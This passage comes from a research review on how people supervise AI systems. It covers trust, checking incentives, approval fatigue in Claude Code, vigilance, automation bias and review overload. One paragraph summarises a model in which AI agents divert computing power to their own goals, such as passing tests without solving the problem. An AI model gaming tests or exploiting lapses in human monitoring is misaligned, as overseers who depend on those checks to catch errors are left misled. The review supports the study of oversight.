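Developers in Bashir and colleagues' model are either safe or unsafe for all ten rounds with a given user, so the user would only need to check once, in the first round. Real developers can release a careful product, win customers and then cut corners, much like the exploiter in the earlier models. Bashir and colleagues leave out this behaviour, so their model omits a reason for users to keep checking and understates the risk of checking less.

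Both papers also assume that a check always reveals the truth. But people often miss errors, and even an unsafe system usually works, so a check may find nothing wrong. Suppose the user who checks one output in ten catches a visible fault in only 70 per cent of her checks. A fault that affects every output then takes about 14 tasks on average to find instead of 10, and the chance that it goes unseen for 20 tasks rises from 12 to 23 per cent. If the fault also affects only one output in five, it takes about 71 tasks on average to find, and there is about an even chance that she will not find it in the 50 tasks she had planned.

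The penalty in Bashir and colleagues' model is also unusually certain. Developers pay it whenever someone uses their unsafe system, even if nobody has checked. A real regulator first has to learn about the problem. If it finds one unsafe system in ten, a fine has to be more than ten times the cost of safety to have the same effect. Users who check and report what they find would make the penalty more effective, and they would also take their business elsewhere. Checking may therefore matter more to developers than the model implies.

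### Making checks cheaper

Bashir and colleagues recommend making systems easier to check through standard documentation, accessible audits and independent evaluations. If one organisation tests a system and publishes the results, thousands of users can read them in minutes instead of each running the same tests. Users are also less tempted to leave checking to others when it takes so little work. A developer's own short safety statement would be just as quick to read, but it would help only if an unsafe developer could not write the same thing.

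Checking may nevertheless become relatively more expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power and accumulated knowledge are rapidly making work cheaper to automate, while checking still depends on scarce experts and on results that can take a long time to appear. The paper predicts that companies will respond by using more unverified output. Under the rule for a single output, a cheaper agent does not make any one check less valuable. But if it produces ten times as many changes and the programmer has the same number of hours, she has to skip checks that would have been worth making.

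More checking can also partly undo its own effect when many companies do it at once. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing power from useful work to other goals, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Diversion also raises the risk of a loss that affects the whole economy. Firms can pay for verification that weakens an agent's incentive to divert. If all of them do so, their agents do more useful work, which raises demand for staff and pushes up wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly restores the incentive to divert, because the agents in this model pursue profits as well as their own goals.

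In Pinter's model, spending more on verification does not always make people better off. A small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can help, because it reduces diversion and the shared risk without reducing useful production. An individual firm has too little incentive to make this shift, since it pays the full cost of its checks while other firms share the benefit of lower risk.

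## How do trust and checking change with experience?

When a programmer starts using a coding agent, she can only guess how often it will make mistakes. Three months later, she has seen it succeed and fail at hundreds of tasks, and she probably supervises it differently. If she trusts it more, she may check its work less. What she finds when she does check also changes how much she trusts it. Researchers have usually studied these two effects separately, and many recorded people's trust or reliance without recording whether anyone checked.

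### Operators and drivers who trust automation watch it less

The classic experiments come from research on industrial plants. In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020), which rebuilt the simulation, describes how it works. Milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, cooler milk returns to the start, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator adjusts the heater by hand, but can either set the pump's flow rate or leave it to an automatic controller. In some versions, the pump ran at the wrong rate, displayed the wrong rate, or both.

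Muir and Moray found that operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. Operators who trusted the automation more also monitored it less. This was an early measurement of a link that many philosophers had proposed on other grounds. However, Lee lists the original participants as six male engineering students, a very small group to generalise from.

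Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other function, but not to separate components. If people treat software the same way, a programmer who catches her agent mishandling dates may start to doubt its other code too, while trusting her other tools as much as before.

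Trust changed very little with experience in these experiments, with a few exceptions. According to Lee's summary, operators' ratings rose over four successive runs with the same version of the pump. In Lee's own work with the rebuilt plant, trust also increased with use, and it recovered after a fault if the machine then ran without errors.

Lee repeated the experiment twice, first with 12 male students and then with 12 engineering students, half of them women. Operators left the pump on automatic about 12 per cent of the time in the original experiment, 64 per cent in the first replication and 27 per cent in the second. Lee suggests that people have become more willing to use automation since the 1980s. That may explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain the gap between the two replications, which were only a few years apart. With groups this small, a few people's habits can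 change the average a lot.

The replications recorded operators' trust, their scores, how often they adjusted the plant by hand (intervention) and how long they left the pump on automatic (reliance). None of these measures shows how often operators looked at the pump, so the replications do not test the inverse relationship between trust and monitoring.

Experience can change reliance without reducing trust. After their first run with the automatic controller in the second replication, 10 of 11 students said they wanted to use it, yet 6 of the 11 controlled the pump by hand in the main sessions. Their confidence in their own ability had grown with practice. When operators rated this confidence above their trust in the pump, they made about 45 manual adjustments per session on average, compared with 19 when they rated their trust higher. Similarly, a programmer may take back a task from her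 agent because she has become better at it, not because she trusts the agent less.

In the same replication, the operators' trust fell when the pump's display was unreliable, but their scores fell when the pump consistently ran at the wrong rate. Their trust therefore depended more on the fault they could see on the screen than on the one that reduced their output. If this is common, people may become wary of a system that shows odd but harmless results and remain comfortable with one whose serious errors are hard to notice.

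Studies of drivers measure monitoring more directly by tracking their eyes. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (2016), 35 people did a visually demanding task in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. People who reported more trust monitored the automation less often, and those whose trust increased during the session tended to monitor less as it went on. The second result is more relevant to the effect of experience because it concerns changes in the same people. The first could simply mean that relaxed people both trust more and look up less.

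A sample of 35 participants is too small to estimate the strength of the relationship precisely. If the correlation were −0.4, for example, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.65 to −0.08, or from a strong relationship to almost none.

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and distinguished three bases of trust: how well the automation does its job (performance), how it works (process), and why its designers made it (purpose). People with more performance-based trust looked at the automated task less often. The other two kinds of trust showed no such correlation, although three experiments might be too few to detect a weak one.

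Pyae surveyed chatbot users about their trust in general, which may be partly why their answers had almost no correlation with double-checking. The drivers rated a particular car they had just watched driving, and the eye tracker recorded their behavior rather than their own account of their habits.

*Keep Your Scanners Peeled* suggests that with further work, researchers could infer drivers' trust from where they look. This would be useful because an eye tracker can measure continuously without interrupting the driver. But as with any measure of trust based on checking, it would work only if other influences on the driver's gaze stayed the same.

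### Experienced programmers approve less and interrupt more

Data from ordinary use of coding agents cover far more people but include no trust ratings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, as they gain experience. By default at the time, the agent asked for approval before each action, but users could let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

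Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than newer users, which suggests that they had not simply stopped monitoring it. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

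Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This change explains both why experienced users approve fewer actions individually and why they interrupt more often. Growing trust could explain the first, but on its own it wouldn't explain the second.

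The growth in automatic approval could account for the entire increase in interruptions, but only if people interrupt far more often with automatic approval than without it. For the overall rate to rise from 5 to 9 per cent as automatic approval goes from 20 to 40 per cent of sessions, users would have to interrupt 21 per cent of turns with automatic approval and 1 per cent without it. This calculation assumes that the rate in each mode stays fixed and that sessions in both modes have the same number of turns. If the real rates are closer together, something else must also have changed. Comparing interruption rates within each mode would show how much of the increase had another cause.

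Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of monitoring, because they show only when a user found a reason to step in. A programmer who follows every step and finds nothing wrong is not counted as interrupting, while one who comes back from lunch, finds the agent stuck and stops it is. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions and found that users were providing missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of them. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In others, users had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves.

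If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or add missing information in only about 3 of every 100 turns. We can't tell from this whether they are careless, because the agent may need no correction in most of the other 97 turns.

### Other explanations for the change

The first alternative explanation is that experienced users attempt harder tasks. Anthropic found that people interrupt more on complex tasks, and it accepts that this could contribute to the rise. Harder tasks also tend to take longer, which leaves more time for an interruption. If the chance of an interruption per minute stayed the same, making turns about 1.8 times as long would be enough to raise the share with an interruption from 5 to 9 per cent.

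Long tasks also make it less practical to approve each action. Anthropic's study also covers agents that other companies built on its models. Human involvement was apparent in 87 per cent of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes mislabelled them as involving a human.

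Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27 per cent over that period. This makes harder tasks a plausible explanation, but the paper compares months rather than new and experienced users.

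The same study found that the agent does more per instruction for people who know the subject well. A typical instruction led to about 5 actions in sessions that Claude rated as novice and 12 in those it rated as expert. After adjusting for the kind and value of the task, the user's occupation and several other factors, each step up the five-point expertise scale went with about 9 per cent more actions, or roughly 40 per cent more from bottom to top. Much of the raw difference therefore reflects who the users were and what they were doing. Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, not experience with Claude Code. Claude based its ratings partly on what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so the ratings themselves depend on how people supervise.

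Another possibility is that individual users hardly change, but those who keep using the system differ from those who stop. Anthropic's figures on automatic approval, published on February 18, 2026, cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between those dates averaged about five a day, including weekends. Such heavy users probably differed from the average newcomer from the start.

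This kind of selection could produce the whole increase in automatic approval. In an invented example, 20 per cent of new users always let the agent run without approval, the rest never do, and nobody switches. If 30 per cent of the first group reach 750 sessions but only 10 per cent of the second group do, then 43 per cent of the users who reach 750 sessions will never have required approval. It is plausible that people who dislike approving actions run more sessions, and that people who distrust the agent give up on it. Researchers could test this by following the same users from their first session onwards.

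Default settings also affect how often users approve actions themselves. When Claude Code asked for approval by default, new users who had never opened the settings looked cautious, but some may have wanted automatic approval from the first day and taken weeks to find out how to turn it on. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several plans began to run in "auto mode" by default on August 14, 2026. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user about each. A new user who approves no actions by hand may now have just kept the default, so later figures on automatic approval will be a weaker measure of trust.

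More recent data in the same announcement show that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to carry out an action but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. This supports the idea that people have moved their attention from individual actions to larger decisions. It is not conclusive, because most actions are probably harmless, and users can reject a sound plan after changing their minds about what they want.

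Many users have also reduced the number of approval requests they get. In June 2026, about half of the agent's command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without approval, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Some of these users may trust the agent, and others may be tired of the requests. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which suggests that practice alone does not make people better at judging which actions to approve.

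Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to make auto mode the default, which would have people approve fewer actions, and it has a commercial interest in customers letting its agents work for longer. The usage data are still informative, but independent evidence would help. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar, which found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. But this finding is about reliance and does not show how much the developers checked the code.

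Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. These figures cover a group of employees over several months in which the agent improved, and they count interventions per session rather than interruptions per turn, so they do not contradict the rise among other users. They do show that people can use an agent more without intervening more, since they have less to correct when it makes fewer mistakes.

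A change in how users monitor the agent fits the data best, because it explains both the fewer approvals and the more frequent interruptions. Harder tasks and selection effects could also produce both, and the published figures can't show which explanation is right. Growing trust is plausible, but nobody asked these users how much they trusted the agent. The figures also don't show whether experienced users check more or less overall, because nobody measured how much they read or watched.

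### How errors change trust

Experimenters can study the effect in the other direction by controlling which errors people see. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images each, along with labels from an AI classifier. Participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. The classifier made either no mistakes or one false alarm, in which it flagged something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm was either mild or severe and came first, last or at a random point in between. Participants then rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

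Trust was lowest after a severe mistake on the last image, averaging 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a mild mistake in the same position. All participants who saw a mistake saw the same number of correct labels, so their ratings depended on more than the classifier's accuracy. One participant wrote that the classifier "only" made one mistake, "but it was a really big one". Another, who saw the mistake first, said the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

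A simple learning rule shows why timing could matter. Suppose people compare each result with what they expected and adjust their trust by a fraction *k* of the difference:

new trust = old trust + *k* × (result − old trust)

Here a correct label counts as 1 and a mistake as 0. Suppose someone starts with a trust level of 0.8 and a *k* of 0.2. If the first of 14 labels is wrong, their trust falls to 0.64, but the 13 correct labels that follow raise it to 0.98. If the last label is wrong, their trust first climbs to 0.99 and then falls to 0.79. Someone who gave all 14 labels equal weight would end up at the same level in both cases. A mistake also lowers trust more when the person expected more of the system, with a fall of 0.20 from a level of 0.99 and 0.16 from 0.8.

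The rule would fit the experiment only if it gave severe errors more weight than mild ones. Participants in the military role who saw a mild mistake last trusted the classifier about as much as those who saw no mistake.

The evidence that a mistake's severity affects trust is stronger than the evidence that its timing does. In the military role, trust was significantly lower after a late, severe mistake than after mild mistakes or none. But Freel and colleagues do not list a significant difference between a severe mistake at the end and an equally severe one at the start, the most informative comparison. Across both roles, average trust was 3.01 when the mistake came last and 3.11 when it came first. When Freel and colleagues excluded people who had seen no mistakes, the effect of timing was still statistically significant, but only just, and the combined effect of timing and severity was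 no longer significant.

The researchers conclude that late, severe errors are especially damaging when the stakes are high, because they found significant differences in the military role and none in the social media role. That difference could be real, but a significant result in one group and not in another does not show that the groups differ. With 16 conditions and about 23 people in each, the experiment could easily miss an effect in one role that it detected in the other. They also found no significant effect of the role itself in the overall analysis.

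It is also unclear how long the effect of a late mistake lasts. The experiment ended after the 14th image, so participants who saw a mistake last had no chance to see the classifier do better. People who keep using a system soon see newer results, and under the learning rule above, five correct labels after the mistake would bring trust back from 0.79 to 0.93. Lee's finding that trust recovered after faults supports this, although some participants in the military role in Freel and colleagues' study remained wary after a severe early mistake despite the correct labels that followed.

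Freel and colleagues did not measure monitoring. Participants had no option to recheck an image at a cost, so we do not know whether those who had lost trust would have checked more. Several wrote that they would trust the classifier only if a person reviewed its decisions, which Freel and colleagues call a "trust but verify" approach. These participants wanted someone to check, but we cannot tell from their comments whether they would have done it themselves.

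### Being able to correct an algorithm

People may also be more willing to use a system when they know they can correct it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had earlier found that people often stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when its forecasts were better than their own. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they looked for a way to prevent this. In some of their experiments, participants forecast students' scores on a standardised test, chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, and were paid partly for accuracy.

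Participants chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could adjust its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seemed to want some control over the result, but not necessarily much. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the algorithm was better than they were.

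These experiments measured reliance, meaning which forecasts people chose to use, but not how carefully people checked them. Adjusting a forecast is a form of intervention, yet a participant could lower one by two points without looking for evidence that it was wrong.

The finding suggests that programmers might also let an agent run without approval because they know they can stop it and undo its changes. A programmer who knows this may rely on the agent for larger tasks even if her opinion of its accuracy has not changed. If this explanation is right, she interrupts more because she has chosen to supervise by stepping in when needed instead of approving each action.

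If even a small amount of control makes people more willing to use an algorithm, a developer could increase reliance by adding a control that does little to prevent errors. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, relying more on the algorithm helped because it forecast better than the participants did. With a less accurate system, the same control could lead people to follow worse advice.

### People learn only from the errors they notice

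The learning rule above assumes that people find out whether each result was right. Outside an experiment, they often find out only if they check. Suppose two programmers use the same agent, which makes a mistake in 5 per cent of tasks, and anyone reading the code would notice it. One programmer reads every change, and the other reads one in ten. After 40 tasks, the chance of having found no mistakes is 13 per cent for the first programmer and 81 per cent for the second. Unless the second programmer learns of the mistakes in some other way, they will probably trust the agent more than the first does, although it is equally reliable for both.

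A researcher who surveyed many such programmers would find that those who check less tend to trust more, even if trust had no effect on how much anyone checked. The studies of drivers' eye movements face the same problem. A driver who rarely looks up sees fewer of the car's mistakes, so looking less could cause trust as well as result from it. Both could happen at once if a driver who trusts the car looks up less, misses its small errors and then has no reason to trust it less.

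Researchers can separate these effects by varying the errors and recording how much people monitor. Freel and colleagues varied the errors but recorded only trust, and the researchers who tracked drivers' eyes recorded both trust and monitoring but didn't show that one caused the other. Muir and Moray came closer, because they varied the quality of the automation and studied both. But operators have a reason to watch a pump that keeps drifting from its target, however much they trust it, so the faults may directly cause part of the link Muir and Moray found between trust and monitoring.

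## Why do people who monitor an AI miss its errors?

Trust is one reason people miss an AI's errors, since they tend to check a system less when they trust it. But even someone who distrusted the system completely would miss errors when tired, or when there was more output than anyone could read. These causes need different remedies, and telling people to be careful does little about most of them.

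### Attention declines during a long watch

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank dial in regular steps. They had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Within the first half-hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the next 75 years of research on this decline, which also affects jobs such as air-traffic control and radiology.

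Since the 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to explain why people miss problems they are watching for. The theory assumes that each item gives the observer an impression of how suspicious it is, and that the observer reports a problem if the impression is strong enough. Observers may start to miss more problems because faulty and sound items have come to look more alike to them, which is called a loss of sensitivity. They may also miss more because they need a stronger impression before reporting a problem, even though they can tell the items apart as well as before. This is called a stricter criterion.

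In the simplest version, both kinds of item produce normally distributed impressions with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, and c is how far the criterion lies above the midpoint. Then

share of faulty items reported = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of sound items reported by mistake = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

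Suppose Bob rereads scans that an AI has labelled, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion (c) of 0. He catches 84 per cent of the wrong labels and questions 16 per cent of the right ones. If tiredness halves his sensitivity, he catches 69 per cent and questions 31 per cent. If instead his criterion rises to 1, he catches 50 per cent and questions 2 per cent. His hospital would need to count both his misses and his false alarms to tell which had happened. A break might help if he is tired, but if his criterion has risen, he may need a reminder of how much harm a missed infection does.

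A programmer watching an agent work is in much the same position as Mackworth's observers, because a dangerous command can scroll past in a moment. Bob can recover from a brief lapse in attention because his scans stay on the screen until he has finished with them.

### Rare errors are harder to find

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In visual search experiments, participants look for a target among other items, such as a weapon in an image of a suitcase. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first found this effect when they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls the effect stubborn and says that trained radiologists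 and airport screeners show it too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), notes that targets appear in well under 1 per cent of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks.

Caruso and colleagues analyse the effect as a shift in criterion. People who expect to find nothing want stronger evidence before they report something. This can be reasonable. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong and Bob's sensitivity is 2, he would make the fewest mistakes with a criterion of about 2.3. He would catch only 10 per cent of the wrong labels, but he would hardly ever question a right one. This would be a bad policy if a missed infection could kill someone and a needless second look took five minutes. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, his best criterion is 0.

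The effect limits how much human checking can add to a very accurate AI. If Wolfe's figures applied to checking AI outputs, a person who checked 1,000 of them would miss 35 of the 500 errors made by a system that was wrong half the time, and 3 of the 10 errors made by a system that was wrong 1 per cent of the time. The more accurate system would still be far safer, but an equally conscientious checker would catch only 70 per cent of its errors, compared with 93 per cent of the other system's.

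### Steady automation gets less attention

Mackworth's observers had no machine to rely on. People who rely on one can also become complacent, which means checking it less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance.

Over four 30-minute sessions, 40 people operated a computer flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than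 people with the variable one.

Some of the constant routines were consistently unreliable, so high reliability alone cannot explain the result. People may stop watching a system once they think they know what it will do, even if they expect it to fail often. A routine whose reliability keeps changing gives them a reason to keep watching.

The participants became complacent only when they had other work. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. This suggests that they had shifted their attention to the steering and fuel tasks rather than lost the ability to concentrate. A programmer who answers email while her agent works divides her attention in the same way. The agent is meant to free her for other work, so she is complacent only if she checks it too rarely, given the harm it could do.

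*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### The machine's answer influences the check

Even someone who examines every output carefully may be influenced by the machine's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. It can lead people to accept a wrong answer, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

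*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

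Such a fall has two possible explanations. A radiologist who has seen the suggested rating may look for features that fit it and find them. Or the radiologist may notice that the rating conflicts with their own reading, but defer to the system because it seems better than they are. The second explanation is more about misjudging the system than failing to see. Ten correct answers in a row are weak evidence that a system is nearly perfect, because a system that is wrong one time in five will produce such a run about one time in nine.

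Physicians can also miss a chatbot's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They were free to ignore ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. Those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, scores on the flawed cases were about 28 points lower.

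Neither experiment shows how much of the loss came from wrong advice misleading people, because both compare people given wrong advice with people given right advice. A physician who ignored the chatbot completely would also do worse than one it had helped. Measuring the harm requires knowing how well people do with no advice.

In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified 216 images alone and then, in a later session, classified them again with advice from a pretend AI. Their average sensitivity was 0.95 alone, 2.46 when the advice was right and 0.28 when it was wrong. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, these figures correspond to accuracies of about 68, 89 and 56 per cent. The computer chose at random which advice would be wrong, so harder images are unlikely to explain the difference. Wrong advice therefore made people less accurate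 than they were alone, though most of the gap came from the benefit of right advice.

### Approval fatigue

Users who have to approve an agent's actions see a long series of requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's engineers write in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people can develop "approval fatigue" over time and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They report that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts.

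Users who approve 93 per cent of requests may still be paying attention. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a user who reads every request and rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99 per cent, only one point less than a user who approves everything without reading. Someone who approves 93 per cent is rejecting more requests than danger alone would explain, perhaps because they have changed their mind or want the agent to do something another way. Most actions are harmless, since they pass Anthropic's automated check.

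People can also agree with an AI often because their own first answers usually match its answers, whether or not they trust it, as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Trust is the Same*.

Researchers need to see how users respond to dangerous requests to identify inattention. Anthropic's paid testers blocked fewer of these requests as a session went on, which is consistent with fatigue. But even at the start, before they had much time to tire, they let through about five in six. Many testers probably did not recognise the danger, and fewer prompts would not have fixed that.

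Both problems are reasons to hand routine approvals to an automated check, as many Claude Code users now do. The check does not get tired, but it also lets some dangerous actions through. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with its own check when the stakes are high.

### More output than people can review

Even alert, well-trained reviewers will miss errors if they have no time to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

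By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it had labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-generated. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical change had also grown, from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
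| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers who read as carefully as before would probably have commented on more changes as the number of changes grew. Still, neither a silent approval nor a high approval rate proves that reviewers skipped the code, since they may have found nothing wrong.

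Overload can make a reviewer miss many more faults. Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each change and catches 70 per cent of the faults, and that each extra minute catches fewer faults than the last, as in Huang and colleagues' model of checking. In a batch with 100 faults, 30 get through. If the numbers of changes and faults both double while the reviewer's hours stay the same, each change gets two and a half minutes and the reviewer catches about 45 per cent of the 200 faults. That is 90 faults caught instead of 70, but 110 get through, nearly four times as many as before.

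The company's data do not show such damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these coarse measures miss defects that nobody has undone and code that will be hard to maintain.

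These results have several possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The earlier human reviews may have prevented few serious faults, so the company lost little by doing fewer of them. Faults may also be accumulating unnoticed, because people now read less of the code and someone has to discover a fault before anyone can undo the change that caused it. A record of failures that customers experienced would help distinguish these explanations.

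### Skills fade without practice

A checker often has to know how to do a task to recognise a wrong answer. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep this ability through practice, which they no longer get when AI takes over the work. It gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may lose the feel for what a contract has left out.

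The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which physicians look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced physicians at four Polish centres that began using AI routinely in late 2021. The physicians used the AI to point out possible growths in some examinations but not in others. Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 later examinations without it. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the link with AI exposure remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

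Because the study compared two periods, other changes at the centres could have contributed to the fall. The physicians may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully once they were used to having help. The decline appeared within months, in physicians who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which arguably fits a change of habit better than forgetting. However, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's results a "reassuring signal" about AI-assisted colonoscopy.

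If the Polish result is right, it is a problem for monitoring whatever its cause, because a physician who finds fewer adenomas without AI will also find fewer of the ones the AI misses.

### Do warnings and first opinions help?

In the experiment with the pretend AI, Peters and Scharlau tested whether telling people to be sceptical makes them less likely to accept wrong advice. They told all participants that the AI performed well but made some errors. They also advised one group to stay cautious and told them that human intuition is a useful guide to possible errors. The AI was right about 90 per cent of the time, except during a middle phase when its accuracy fell in stages to 45 per cent.

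The sceptical group accepted 44 per cent of the wrong advice and the other group 46 per cent, too small a difference to show a benefit. But the sceptical group gained less from right advice, and its overall improvement over working alone was 0.85 units of sensitivity, compared with 0.89 for the other group. Peters and Scharlau conclude that the warning worsened performance, but they call this only a "small tendency", and one of their four sub-experiments pointed the other way, so it is safer to conclude only that the warning did not help.

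A general warning does not identify which outputs are wrong. Someone who discounts all advice equally will reject some errors but also a lot of good advice, because a good system gives far more good advice than bad. Participants who reported more trust in the AI likewise gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice. Peters and Scharlau see a lesson here for chatbot disclaimers, but their participants read the warning only at the start, and a reminder at the right moment might work better. The 2010 review concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, although under the EU's AI Act the people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to stay alert to it.

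Another proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which should protect them from anchoring. A 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that this reduced overreliance, meaning acting on wrong AI output. Spillner and colleagues did not find this benefit. They had 298 people predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of the students. About half the participants saw the advice immediately, and the rest gave their own answer first.

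Participants who decided first were more likely to accept the wrong advice. Their odds of accepting it were about 1.6 times as high in the statistical model, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 61 per cent. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to a second opinion.

This result rests on four wrong answers, and the participants had nothing to lose by being wrong, so it does not show that deciding first is generally harmful. In an earlier study that Spillner and colleagues cite, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often. Deciding first may work better for experts with good reason to stand by their own reading, but it means doing the whole task by hand.

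### Remedies that have worked

More successful remedies direct people's attention to particular outputs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 physicians who already had training in AI. The cases came with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors.

One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The researchers averaged the ratings from three AI models from different families.

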